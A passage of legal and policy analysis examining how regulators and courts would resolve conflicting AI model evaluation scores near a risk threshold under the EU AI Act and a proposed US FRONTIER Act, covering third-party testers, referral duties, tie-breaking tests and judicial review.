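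If the dispute went to court, EU judges would check that the Commission's evidence was accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, but they would not rerun the test. They generally leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions. A developer would therefore have a stronger case if it showed that a task was faulty, or that the model grading the answers was too lenient, than if it presented a lower score. The Court of Justice could also cancel or change any fine the Commission had imposed.

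If the 57 had come from an institute outside the EU, such as Britain's AISI, the finding would have no standing of its own under the Act. The scientific panel could send the AI Office an alert based on it, and the Office could then run its own evaluation. That would produce a third score, and the Act doesn't state how much weight the first two should keep.

### A conflict under the FRONTIER Act

Now suppose the July FRONTIER Act is in force. A developer's framework again sets its threshold at 50. NIST's testing center scores the model at 52, and the developer's licensed IVO scores it at 48. Like bodies A and B, both testers use the same method, and ordinary scatter could easily explain the gap.

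The IVO doesn't have to refer anything to the Secretary, because that duty arises only if the IVO itself determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Another body's higher score is not such a determination. If the IVO accepted the center's result as new information that invalidated its earlier approval, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. But it could also reasonably stand by its conclusion after considering the score of 52.

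The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't mention NIST's center. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, so its result would easily reach the Secretary and the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could then use section 5(h), which allows an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This provision is the closest the bill comes to a procedure for conflicting results.

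A third test would break the tie between the first two scores, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but a model this close to it could easily score above or below. The bill also doesn't specify whether the third test must use the same harness, whether a different IVO must run it, or whether officials should average the three scores, go with the majority or take the highest.

To restrict the model, the Secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a score of 52 on a set of hacking tasks is far from enough to show that by itself. The Secretary would also have to consider the model's safeguards, who can use it and how likely a serious attack is. The bill attaches no consequence to crossing the threshold itself, but it requires developers to have thresholds and follow their frameworks. A developer that had promised in its framework to add safeguards at 50 might therefore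 face a compliance problem long before it faced an emergency order. Its auditor would then have to decide, again without a rule, whether the IVO's score of 48 justified not adding them.

Section 8(b) could resolve this conflict. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on a finding, it requires a technical assessment using those methods before the finding is made. A published method could include a decision rule, and under the stricter of the two rules worked out earlier, neither score would be enough to clear the model. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a provisional order can be issued without the assessment.

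If the Secretary issued a final order, the developer would cite the IVO's score of 48 in court. The order would be vulnerable if it never mentioned the IVO's contrary report, but would have a good chance of surviving if it explained that the scores were statistically indistinguishable and that the Secretary had decided to err on the side of safety. The court would then be upholding the Secretary's choice about who should bear the risk of error, without finding that the model was above 50.

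The outcome might be different if the scores were reversed, with the IVO at 52 and the center at 48. If the IVO judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours, whatever the center had found. The Secretary could decline to act based on the center's lower score, and the bill doesn't require a written explanation. Under the bill, a developer can get a hearing and go to court over an order against it, but the IVO can't appeal if the Secretary doesn't act on its warning.
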